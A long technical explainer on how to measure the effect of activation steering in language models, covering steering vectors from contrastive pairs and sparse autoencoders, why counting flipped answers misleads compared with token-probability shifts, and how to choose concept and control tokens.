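# Measuring activation steering by shifts in token probability

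## What steering does and what can be read from the output

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it runs, leaving the weights and prompt unchanged. Usually, someone picks a vector that they think represents a concept, such as weddings or flattery, and adds it to that state at one layer. People use steering to control models with little compute, and to test whether a pattern inside a model affects the text it produces. In both cases, they need to know whether the output changed, in which direction, and by how much.

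### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token in the text so far into a vector (1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of what happens inside a transformer. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. So at any depth the residual stream is the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Some of what they add comes from earlier positions in the text, which is how the word "Paris" in one sentence can affect a prediction three sentences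 later.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. All tokens share the same denominator, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator, leaving p(a)/p(b) = exp(z_a − z_b). A logit gap of 1 between two tokens therefore means that one is about 2.72 times as probable as the other, regardless of the logits of the remaining 50,000 tokens.

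Generating text requires a rule for picking a token from this distribution. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the two simplest rules, which are to take the most probable token every time or to draw one at random according to the probabilities. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

### The intervention

Steering adds one step in the middle of this:

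h ← h + αv

The vector h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. The choice of layer determines how many later layers can act on the change. Experimenters generally find a good layer and strength by search. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried every layer of four models at α = −1 and α = +1, then tested nine strengths between −2 and 2 on the nine layers around the best one. α means little by itself, because the size of the push also depends on the length of v.

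Experimenters also choose which token positions get the addition, a choice the equation doesn't show. Some steer every position after the prompt, and others steer only the position just before the answer.

The effect of adding αv is easiest to see at the end of the network, where the unembedding matrix W turns the hidden state h into logits. If we ignore the normalisation step that real models apply before W, the steered logits are W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so each token's logit moves by α times the dot product of v with that token's row of W. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses this simplification to derive how probabilities respond to α. In a real model steered at a middle layer, the later layers transform the change nonlinearly, so inspecting v does not reveal the result. Measuring it requires running the model with and without the addition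 and comparing the outputs.

### Where the vector comes from

One common way to get the steering vector v is to subtract one set of activations from another. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and used the difference between the two sets of activations as v. With v added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than the intended one.

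Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took two-option questions about a behaviour. One of them asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Each question appears twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour at the end and once with the other letter. The steering vector is the mean difference in activations at that letter:

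v = (1/N) Σ_i [h(question i, matching answer) − h(question i, opposite answer)]

Whatever the two versions share cancels out, and averaging over a few hundred questions smooths out much of the rest. Raj used 204 to 900 pairs per behaviour.

The direction left after the subtraction may not be the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then shuffled the letters at test time and kept the vectors fixed. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering still moved the score by 3.00 (on a log-likelihood scale) towards the letters that had been right during construction, while the score for the intended meanings moved slightly the wrong way, by −0.33. Those vectors were largely pushing towards a letter. On a different dataset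 of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, so this is a risk of the method but doesn't always happen.

The other common source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. For an activation x, the SAE's encoder computes a list of feature activations z_j, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of x:

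x̂ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here b is a constant vector, and d_j is the column of the decoder matrix that belongs to feature j (some papers transpose the matrix and call it a row). That column is a direction in the residual stream, so it can serve as v. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on any one token. An SAE learns its features without labels, and people name them afterwards by looking at the text that activates them most strongly. For one of Templeton and colleagues' features, that text was nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge, though similar bridges and other monuments also activated it weakly.

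Some experimenters simply add αd_j to the residual stream, as in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp the feature: they set z_j to a fixed value α, decode, and then add back the part of x that the SAE had failed to rebuild. This looks like a different operation but it works out to

x + (α − z_j)d_j

which is the same addition with a strength that varies from token to token, depending on how active the feature already was. Leaving out the add-back step matters more. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pass the decoder's output straight on to the next layer, and under that scheme the activation changes even at zero strength, because an imperfect copy has replaced it.

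*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, a quick way to guess what a direction will do. The method multiplies a vector from the middle of the network by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The list is often meaningless at early layers. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it made no sense before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

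### What to look at afterwards

The crudest measure is whether steering changes the top token. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct label statements as true or false, and counted answer flips, the cases where an intervention switched the label.

If a question has fixed options, their probabilities give more information than the most probable option alone. Panickssery and colleagues reported the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. For corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) in Llama 2 13B Chat, this was 0.45 at α = −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at α = +1. Raj rescales the probabilities of the two options so that they sum to one. This is convenient, but it ignores the rest, so the score can look normal even when the model has moved nearly all of its probability to other tokens.

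An experimenter can also do without the options and track the probability of any tokens. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL over about 500,000 tokens of web text with and without a steering vector for weddings, and compared the log-probabilities token by token. The tokens whose log-probabilities rose the most were mainly about weddings.

Researchers can also compare the entire distribution before and after steering. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The most effective intervention in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment produced a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, while random interventions of the same size stayed near zero. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a push towards "Paris" and a push towards gibberish can produce the same value.

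All of these come from the next-token distribution, with no need to let the model write anything. The alternative is to generate text and examine that. For some concepts counting words is enough: with the weddings vector at its best layer, more than 90% of Turner and colleagues' completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without it. Counting words does not work for flattery or refusal, so experimenters hand the text to a second model to grade. Their scales differ a lot:

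- Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10.
- AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, has a judge give 0 to 2 points each for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. It combines them with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them sinks the total.
- In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), the judge compares steered with unsteered text on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no difference.

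Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores and open-ended answers can support different conclusions about steering.

### Readable and causal

Readers can easily confuse the claim that a feature can be read from the activations with the claim that it changes the output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) gives usable definitions of both. A quantity is readable if a linear classifier can decode it from the activations better than chance. It is causal if an edit along the classifier's direction changes the answer score by more than matched control edits do.

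A feature can be readable on a prompt without being causal there. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a model asked for the colour of grass activates several features related to green. Two of them look interchangeable, because similar texts activate them and the logit lens gives green-related tokens for both. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature had connections to hexadecimal colour codes, and when the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue). Because a feature can be causal for one prompt and inert for another, a null result on a single prompt is weak evidence that the feature does nothing.

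That is one hand-picked pair, but Tiwari and colleagues checked the same thing on a larger scale. They used a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) that detects whether a statement is true. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and ranked them again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, although chance would have given fewer than one. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

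Arad and colleagues found a related split in Google's Gemma 2 models. Features in early layers tend to match the tokens that activate them and have almost no effect on the next token, while features in later layers do the reverse. One early feature was active on the word "primary", and the logit lens returned only spellings of "primary". Steering strongly with this feature made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though continuing from "primary".

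Steering tests the second claim. It changes the activations along one direction, keeps the prompt and weights fixed, and shows whether the output changes. It does not quite show that the model relies on that direction without intervention, since a large enough change along almost any direction will alter something in the output. Removing a feature, as Tiwari and colleagues did, comes closer to testing that reliance.

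### A toy case

In an invented example, a model receives the prompt "My favourite city is". Without steering, it gives "London" a probability of 0.40 and "Paris" a probability of 0.02 as the next token, where each name is a single token. The other 0.58 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

The experimenter wants to steer towards Paris. The vector could be the mean activation on sentences about Paris minus the mean on the same sentences with other cities substituted (CAA), or the decoder column of an SAE feature that is active on text about Paris. London starts out 20 times as probable as Paris, so its logit is higher by ln 20, or about 3.0. Steering has to close that gap before Paris can overtake London, but the probability of Paris can start to rise long before then.

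## Why counting changed answers is a poor measure

In the toy case, London's logit starts 3.0 nats above Paris's (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). The model and the prompt determine this gap before any steering, so a count of changed answers depends on the gap as well as on the steering.

### The gap and the push

Write g for the gap between the top token and the target token:

g = z_top − z_target = ln(p_top / p_target)

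Steering changes both logits, by Δz_top and Δz_target. The target overtakes the top token when

Δz_target − Δz_top > g

The left side is the push, which the experimenter wants to measure. A flip count records only whether the push was bigger than g.

Suppose steering adds 1.5 to Paris's logit and leaves every other logit alone. Paris's new probability is

0.02 × e^1.5 / (1 + 0.02 × (e^1.5 − 1)) ≈ 0.084

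Paris is now about four times as probable as before. London has fallen from 0.40 to 0.37 but is still the answer, so the flip count is zero. The push would have to double to 3.0 to make the two cities equally probable, at 0.29 each.

On another prompt, London might start with a probability of 0.30 and Paris with 0.29. The difference in their log probabilities is ln(0.30/0.29), or 0.034, so a meaningless shift of 0.05 toward Paris is enough to change the answer.

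| Paris before | London before | Push on Paris's logit | Paris after | London after | Change in Paris's log-probability | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | +1.5 | 0.084 | 0.374 | +1.43 | No |
| 0.29 | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.300 | 0.296 | +0.04 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | −1.5 | 0.0045 | 0.406 | −1.48 | No |

So flip counts can miss a large effect and count a trivial one. They fail differently in the last row, where steering away from Paris cuts its probability by more than three quarters but causes no flip, because Paris was never the top answer. Most concepts are not the top answer for most prompts, so flips are close to useless for measuring suppression. They also miss steering that strengthens a concept that is already the top answer, such as raising Paris from 0.5 to 0.9.

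Using more prompts does not fix this. If every prompt gets the same push, the flip rate is the share of prompts with a gap smaller than that push. For example, suppose two vectors each add exactly 1.5 nats to their own concept's token. If the gaps on the first concept's prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 3 nats, half the answers flip. If the gaps on the second concept's prompts run from 2 to 6 nats, none flip. Someone comparing flip rates would conclude that only the first concept is steerable, even though both vectors shifted their tokens by the same amount.

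Flip rates are safer for comparing several interventions on the same prompts with the same target, because then they all face the same gaps.

### Gaps in real models

Compressing a model, for example by storing its weights at lower precision, disturbs its outputs without targeting any particular answer. This makes it a convenient way to see how much the gap matters. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with the originals on multiple-choice questions and measured the margin, which is the difference in probability between the best and second-best options. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama 2 70B Chat had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The difference in margins probably explains this, since answers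 with low margins changed more often.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for small disturbances of this kind:

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × E|Δg| / 2

E|Δg| is the average size of the change in the gap between the top two tokens. ρ(0) is the density of gaps at zero, meaning the share of positions per nat that are on the verge of changing. The 2 is there because an undirected disturbance widens the gap as often as it narrows it. Steering is directed, so the 2 doesn't apply, but the number of changed answers still depends on how many positions are near-ties.

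Some of those near-ties are exact ties. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format that rounds logits to values 0.0625 to 0.25 nats apart, and Felicio found that the top two tokens tied in a median of 1.16% of steps. The smallest disturbances mostly flip answers where the top two tokens are tied.

Counting changed answers can also miss a large effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone the model has to name. The log-probability of "Mary" was on average 3.5 nats higher than that of "John", which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable. They then replaced the value along one direction in a middle layer's activations with the value from a sentence that had the names in the other order. This removed 46.7% of the gap on average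 but changed only 4.2% of the answers.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the first number is the better measure of success, because several parts of a model often contribute to the same output, and three contributions of this size would change the answer reliably. However, they conclude that this particular direction is misleading, because the replacement activated a pathway dormant in normal runs. The continuous measure correctly gave the size of the change in the output, 46.7%, but that change was poor evidence about how the model normally does the task.

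Flip counts also make it hard to divide credit between steering vectors. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this problem for discrete measures in general. Suppose two vectors each add 1.6 nats to Paris's logit. Neither flips the answer alone, but together they add 3.2 nats and flip it. Whichever vector the experimenter adds second then appears to have caused the whole change.

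### Short-sighted steering that the text did not show

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an early example from steering itself in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They used a CAA vector to push Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, towards short-sighted choices. To make this harder, they told the model in the system prompt that it was farsighted. The user then offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model replied that, as a farsighted individual, it would prefer to wait, so judging by the text, steering had failed.

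Steering changed the next-token probabilities substantially. Without steering, the most probable tokens were "option" (0.387), "latter" (0.307) and "wait" (0.139), followed by "better" (0.05), "later" (0.029) and "long" (0.018). None of the top ten was short-sighted. "Immediate" was not among them, so its probability was at most about 0.004, the probability of the tenth token. With steering, "latter" and "immediate" each had 0.39, "shorter" had 0.10, "short" had 0.06, and "option" fell to 0.03.

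The probability of "immediate" therefore rose about a hundredfold or more, an increase of at least 4.6 nats in log probability. The short-sighted words "immediate", "shorter" and "short" had a combined probability of 0.55, so a different random seed could easily have produced one of them.

The top token changed here from "option" to "latter", but neither word is short-sighted. This would count as a success, for the wrong reason, if we counted all changes, but as a failure if we counted only changes to a short-sighted answer. This is a single prompt chosen to make the point, so we can't use it to estimate how often an effect of this size goes unseen in the text.

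### Jumps that come from the scoring

A similar argument arose over "emergent abilities", which small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and the tokens are treated as independent, the expected score is p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which can look like a sudden new ability on a graph. Multiple-choice scoring is even more abrupt, because a question scores 0 until the right option becomes more probable than the others, and 1 from then on.

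They tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens instead of exact-match accuracy, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they used exact matching with many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

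Like a multiple-choice score, a flip is all-or-nothing, so a graph of flips against steering strength can show a sudden jump even when the logits change steadily. Suppose Paris's logit starts 3 below the top answer's, and each unit of α adds 0.5 to it while the top answer's logit stays fixed. The answer stays the same up to α = 6 and flips just above 6, although Paris's logit rises at the same rate throughout. With many prompts, the single step becomes a curve, and its steepest part may only mark the strength needed to close the most common starting gap.

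Later work has limited the argument's scope. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The turning point remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, the models' results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous error score.

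The evidence is mixed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Sun and Wang's analysis of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues had said only that some of the claimed abilities were mirages.

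A sudden rise in changed answers under steering therefore doesn't show whether the model itself changed suddenly. A continuous measure can help settle this, but being continuous is not enough. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions correlated with the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when the probabilities were rescaled so that the listed options summed to one, and it was lower still when the score was accuracy.

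Their explanation is that the last two scores also depend on the probability of a few specific wrong options. Counting changed answers has the same weakness. If steering lowers London's logit for an unrelated reason, Paris can become the top answer without gaining on the rest of the vocabulary.

### When flips are the right thing to count

The best argument for counting flips is that users see them. If a model always takes its most probable token, raising the probability of Paris from 0.02 to 0.084 does not change the word it produces at that point. If the model samples, Paris goes from appearing in about 2 runs in 100 to about 8. Dutta and colleagues defend flips because someone asking a question usually cares about the answer, not the distribution behind it.

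They also found flips more informative than accuracy, because right answers that become wrong and wrong answers that become right cancel out in the accuracy score. Six compression schemes left accuracy within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

Flips can sometimes be a good guide to the size of a change. Felicio compared flip rates with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the median ratio between the two was 1.05. This strongly supports counting flips, at least over long stretches of text and for changes that resemble random noise in the logits. Steering experiments usually use a chosen direction and often a small set of prompts, so there is little reason to expect the same ratio.

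Counting changed answers suits decisions with a fixed cut-off. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), the decision is whether a model calls an external tool or answers without one. The experimenters steered 100 held-out examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. They tested suppressing tool calls only on examples where the unsteered model made one, and inducing them only where it didn't. This avoids the problem in the third row of the table, because the behaviour being suppressed always starts as the model's top choice. The share of decisions that change is then a reasonable main measure, though a low share could mean either that the vector was weak or that the model strongly favoured its original decision.

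Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a continuous measure when searching for the parts of a model that matter, because the aim is to find partial effects. When checking a finished hypothesis, they accept accuracy, since the hypothesis may be specifically about whether the model answers correctly. They also advise computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports both whether the correct option ends up with the highest logit and how far its logit moved relative to the average across the options.

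A steering experiment should report both the flip rate and the shifts in token probability whenever it makes a claim about behaviour. This takes little extra work. Experimenters need to record the gap between the top token and the target before steering, the target's log-probability before and after, and the new top token. Readers can calculate the flip rate from these values but can't recover the shifts from the flip rate alone. The baseline gaps also help explain why the two measures disagree. If many answers flip after tiny shifts, the top token and the target were probably nearly tied before steering. If the shifts are large but few answers flip, steering probably had a real effect that was smaller than the gap.

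## Choosing the tokens that stand for a concept

In the toy case the target is one word, so it is obvious which probability to record. Most concepts can appear as several different words. A model steered towards weddings might write "bride", "married" or "dress", and the experimenter has to decide which of these to count. The chosen words are the concept tokens, and choosing different ones can turn a strong result into a null one.

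### Turner and colleagues' check on the whole vocabulary

Turner and colleagues avoided choosing tokens to stand for weddings in an early experiment, which compared GPT-2-XL's log-probabilities on web text with and without a weddings vector. They built the vector by subtracting the model's activations on a blank space from its activations on "weddings". The text was 500 documents (about 500,000 tokens) from a pool in which half the documents contained a wedding-related word. They averaged the change in log-probability for each distinct token that appeared more than 20 times.

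"Bride" rose the most, by 1.62 nats, which made it about five times as probable. "Wedding" and "weddings" each rose by about 1.0, "married" by 0.86 and "marry" by 0.59. "Image" fell the most, by only 0.37, and the tokens that fell had no common theme.

A word list can miss both relevant tokens and side effects of steering. For other tests, Turner and colleagues used a list of nine words: wedding, weddings, wed, marry, married, marriage, bride, groom and honeymoon. Only five of the ten tokens that rose most are on that list. The other five are "br" (+1.14), "OG" (+0.87), "08" (+0.71), "dating" (+0.60) and "dress" (+0.60). A more thorough list might have included "dress" and "dating", and "br" is probably a piece of a longer word. But there was no obvious reason to list "OG" or "08", whose probabilities at least doubled. Turner and colleagues guess that the model represents these two tokens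 in directions that overlap with the wedding ones.

The check has limits too. It measured how well the steered model predicted wedding words where a human writer had already used them, not whether it would bring up weddings unprompted. Someone also had to judge that the top ten were mostly about weddings.

### Why the list has to come first

Choosing the concept tokens from those that rose after steering guarantees a positive result, even if the vector represents nothing. Suppose a random vector shifts every token's log-probability by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the ten that rise most will gain about 1.1 nats on average, which roughly triples their probability.

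Neuroscientists call this double dipping. *Mass-Univariate Hypothesis Testing on MEEG Data using Cross-Validation* (2014), a paper on brain recordings, defines it as using the same data to select something and to analyze what was selected. The usual remedy is to select on one half of the data and test on the other, but that doesn't work well here. A random vector added late in the network raises the probability of mostly the same tokens on every prompt, so tokens picked on half the prompts will also rise on the other half. That rise is real but unrelated to the concept, so the tokens have to be chosen from a source other than the steered output.

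Picking tokens after seeing the results is fine for other questions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues wanted to know how a token's probability changes as steering gets stronger, so they plotted the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. The shapes of those curves are informative, but their high values at α = 200 only reflect how the tokens were chosen.

### Where the words come from

A researcher can write the list of tokens by hand. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tests a Paris vector with the set {Paris, France, Eiffel, French}. If the probability of these tokens rises, the vector has favoured a concept that a person chose without looking at the vector. People usually want to make this claim, so a hand-written list is the best default. However, the results depend on how well the researcher chooses the tokens. Pres and colleagues point out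 that a badly chosen list for one behaviour makes comparisons with other behaviours unfair.

An SAE feature's label can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The text that most strongly activated the feature suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases in which a model says it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity had such a disclaimer. With the feature amplified to a strength of 500, the model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A list of disclaimer words would have captured the drop in disclaimers but missed the philosophical voice that replaced them.

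Arad and colleagues use a feature's own top tokens, applying the logit lens to its decoder column and taking the top 20. This requires no human judgement and works for thousands of features. However, these are the tokens that the feature's direction pushes up most when it reaches the unembedding matrix, so they would rise even if the later layers did nothing. A positive result therefore means that the later layers did not cancel this direct push.

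Taimeskhanov and colleagues have a result that shows how weak this can be. They write the steered logits as

z(α) = W · LN(h + αv + R(α))

where LN is the final normalisation and R(α) is everything else that steering changes in the later layers. They prove that R(α) stays bounded, so as α grows, the logits approach W · LN(v), which is the logit lens applied to v. At a high enough strength, then, the top logit-lens tokens of any vector become the model's top tokens, even if the vector is random.

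The test is informative at ordinary strengths because it can fail, as it did for Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature. A feature whose top tokens were all forms of "hair" did make the model write about hair. The method is therefore useful for finding features that directly affect the output, but showing that a feature represents hair requires words from a source other than the feature's own top tokens.

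**Words from a corpus.** An experimenter can compare text that has a property with text that lacks it, and keep the words that differ most. *LocUS* (2026) scores each word w by

KL_w = p_S(w) log [p_S(w) / p_D(w)]

where p_S and p_D are the word's frequencies in the two collections, slightly smoothed to avoid zeros. The score is high for words that are both common in the first collection and much rarer in the second. The method drops stop words such as "the", keeps the top 70 in each direction, and combines them into a dictionary of about 140 words. *LocUS* uses this dictionary to construct its steering method, but the recipe would also work for measurement. In that case the two directions should stay separate, since one holds the concept's words and the other holds words typical of its absence.

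Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their words from 4,000 answers by the unsteered Qwen3-1.7B, half to introspective questions such as "what fascinates you?" and half to practical ones such as requests for recipes. They kept nouns that appeared in at least 25% of the introspective answers and at most 0.2% of the practical ones. Ten nouns qualified, and they removed "nature" and "universe" as too generic. This lowered the share of introspective answers containing a listed word from 88.8% to 81.7%.

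A rise in corpus words means that the output has become more like one collection than the other. The cause may be the concept or any other difference between the collections, such as topic, formality or length. About a third of the lists in *LocUS* also needed manual filtering, so the procedure is not fully automatic.

**Answer options.** When the prompt is a question with fixed options, the options are the concept tokens. A positive result then means that the model favours an option in that format, which may not carry over to free text. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change that made its tone more formal. With options (A) and (B) in the prompt, it chose to authorise the change. Without them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Experimenters should also relabel lettered options,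 in case the vector pushes towards a letter rather than the answer it labels, as some of Gao and colleagues' vectors did.

### From words to tokens

A single word can correspond to several tokens. Most tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word, so " leaf" and "leaf" are different tokens with separate probabilities, and capitalisation creates more variants. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of models that describe other models' activations, notes that the version without a space is natural right after an opening quotation mark, while the version with a space may be natural mid-sentence. The study uses the larger of the two probabilities. Adding them is slightly better, because only one token can come next, so the sum is the probability of seeing either form.

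Automatically generated lists can also include many variants of the same word. The top five tokens for Arad and colleagues' hair feature are " hair", " Hair", " hairs", "hair" and "Hair", so a list of 20 tokens may contain only a few distinct words.

Some words have no token of their own. GPT-2 has a single token for " weddings", but it splits "Weddings" into "W", "edd" and "ings". A simple solution is to use only the first piece. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests "Par" for "Paris, France" where a tokeniser splits the name. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the words for a concept in a given language, such as "nu" for "nuage", French for "cloud". This works when the first piece is distinctive, but "W" begins many other words and "nu" is also French for "naked".

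The problem affects whole words as well. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, use the sentence "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the probability of " mat" includes every case in which the model is on its way to "matron". Their correction multiplies by the chance that the word really ends there:

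P(mat) = P(" mat") × P(next token starts with a space, given " mat") / P(current token starts with a space)

Without a correction for where a word ends, a set that contains both "mat" and "matron" counts some probability twice. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) adds that the first word in a sequence needs its own correction, because tokenisers that attach the space to the start of a word usually leave it off there.

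The more expensive solution is to score the entire word. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) does this for the labels SUPPORTS, which Llama's tokeniser splits into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES, which becomes "REF" and "UTES". The log-probability of a word with pieces y_1 to y_m is the sum

log P(word) = Σ_i log P(y_i | prompt, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

In rare cases, one label had the most probable first token but the other label was more probable in full. Wu and colleagues also scored full sequences. In their data, first-token scoring and two other choices had together produced a spurious trend with model size. When a word has more than one token, scoring all of them is worth the extra computation.

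Synonyms cause a different kind of error. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) showed that words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. If a list has "computer" but not "PC", a vector that shifts probability from "computer" to "PC" appears to suppress the concept. For questions with fixed options, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from synonyms cannot have changed the answer if the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if two options have probabilities 0.55 and 0.40, the remaining 0.05 is smaller than the gap of 0.15.

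### Words that are already in the vector

Turner and colleagues built their vector from the word "weddings", so the increased probability of "weddings" is not very surprising. The vector may have just carried the word forward. The rise in "bride" is better evidence, since that word was not in the prompt. Wu and colleagues' Paris vector has the same problem. They averaged activations over English and Chinese sentences that either named Paris or described it as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", and their concept set includes both "Paris" and "Eiffel". They recommend that future work repeat the test with vectors built from text that leaves out the name.

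Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, got around this by measuring in a different language. They worked with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. They pushed tokens towards the experts that Chinese religious words normally use, rather than adding a vector, and then measured the probability of English religious words. The English words became 7.1 times as probable as under a push towards random experts. On a second list that played no part in the construction, the ratio was 12.4. Copying can't explain this, because the Chinese and English sets have no tokens in common.

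Their design also shows why the language of a token list matters. If steering towards religion had made the model switch to Chinese, the probability of the tokens on an English list could have fallen even as the concept became more prominent. For multilingual models, researchers need either a list in each language the model is likely to use or a check that the language hasn't changed.

### Behaviours with no vocabulary

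Unlike religion, dishonesty has no vocabulary of its own. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded some of the most probable tokens after very strong steering towards various traits. They found "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy; "absurd", "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual" for lying; and "you", "superior" and "brilliant" for sycophancy. Few people would put "truth" on a list of tokens for lying, and "you" is too common to represent sycophancy.

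Pres and colleagues use whole continuations instead of single words. They had GPT-4 write two replies to each of 50 open-ended prompts, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite, and measured how probable each reply was with and without steering. This works for almost any behaviour a person can illustrate. However, GPT-4's replies may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write, so a change in their probability may be a poor guide to the text Llama 2 produces. The method is still better than a word list for abstract behaviours.

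### Control tokens

A rise in the probability of "Paris" might mean that steering favoured Paris, cities, proper nouns or rare words in general. Control tokens help distinguish these possibilities. If both "Paris" and "Tokyo" rise by 2 nats, steering has probably favoured cities. If only "Paris" rises, the effect is more specific.

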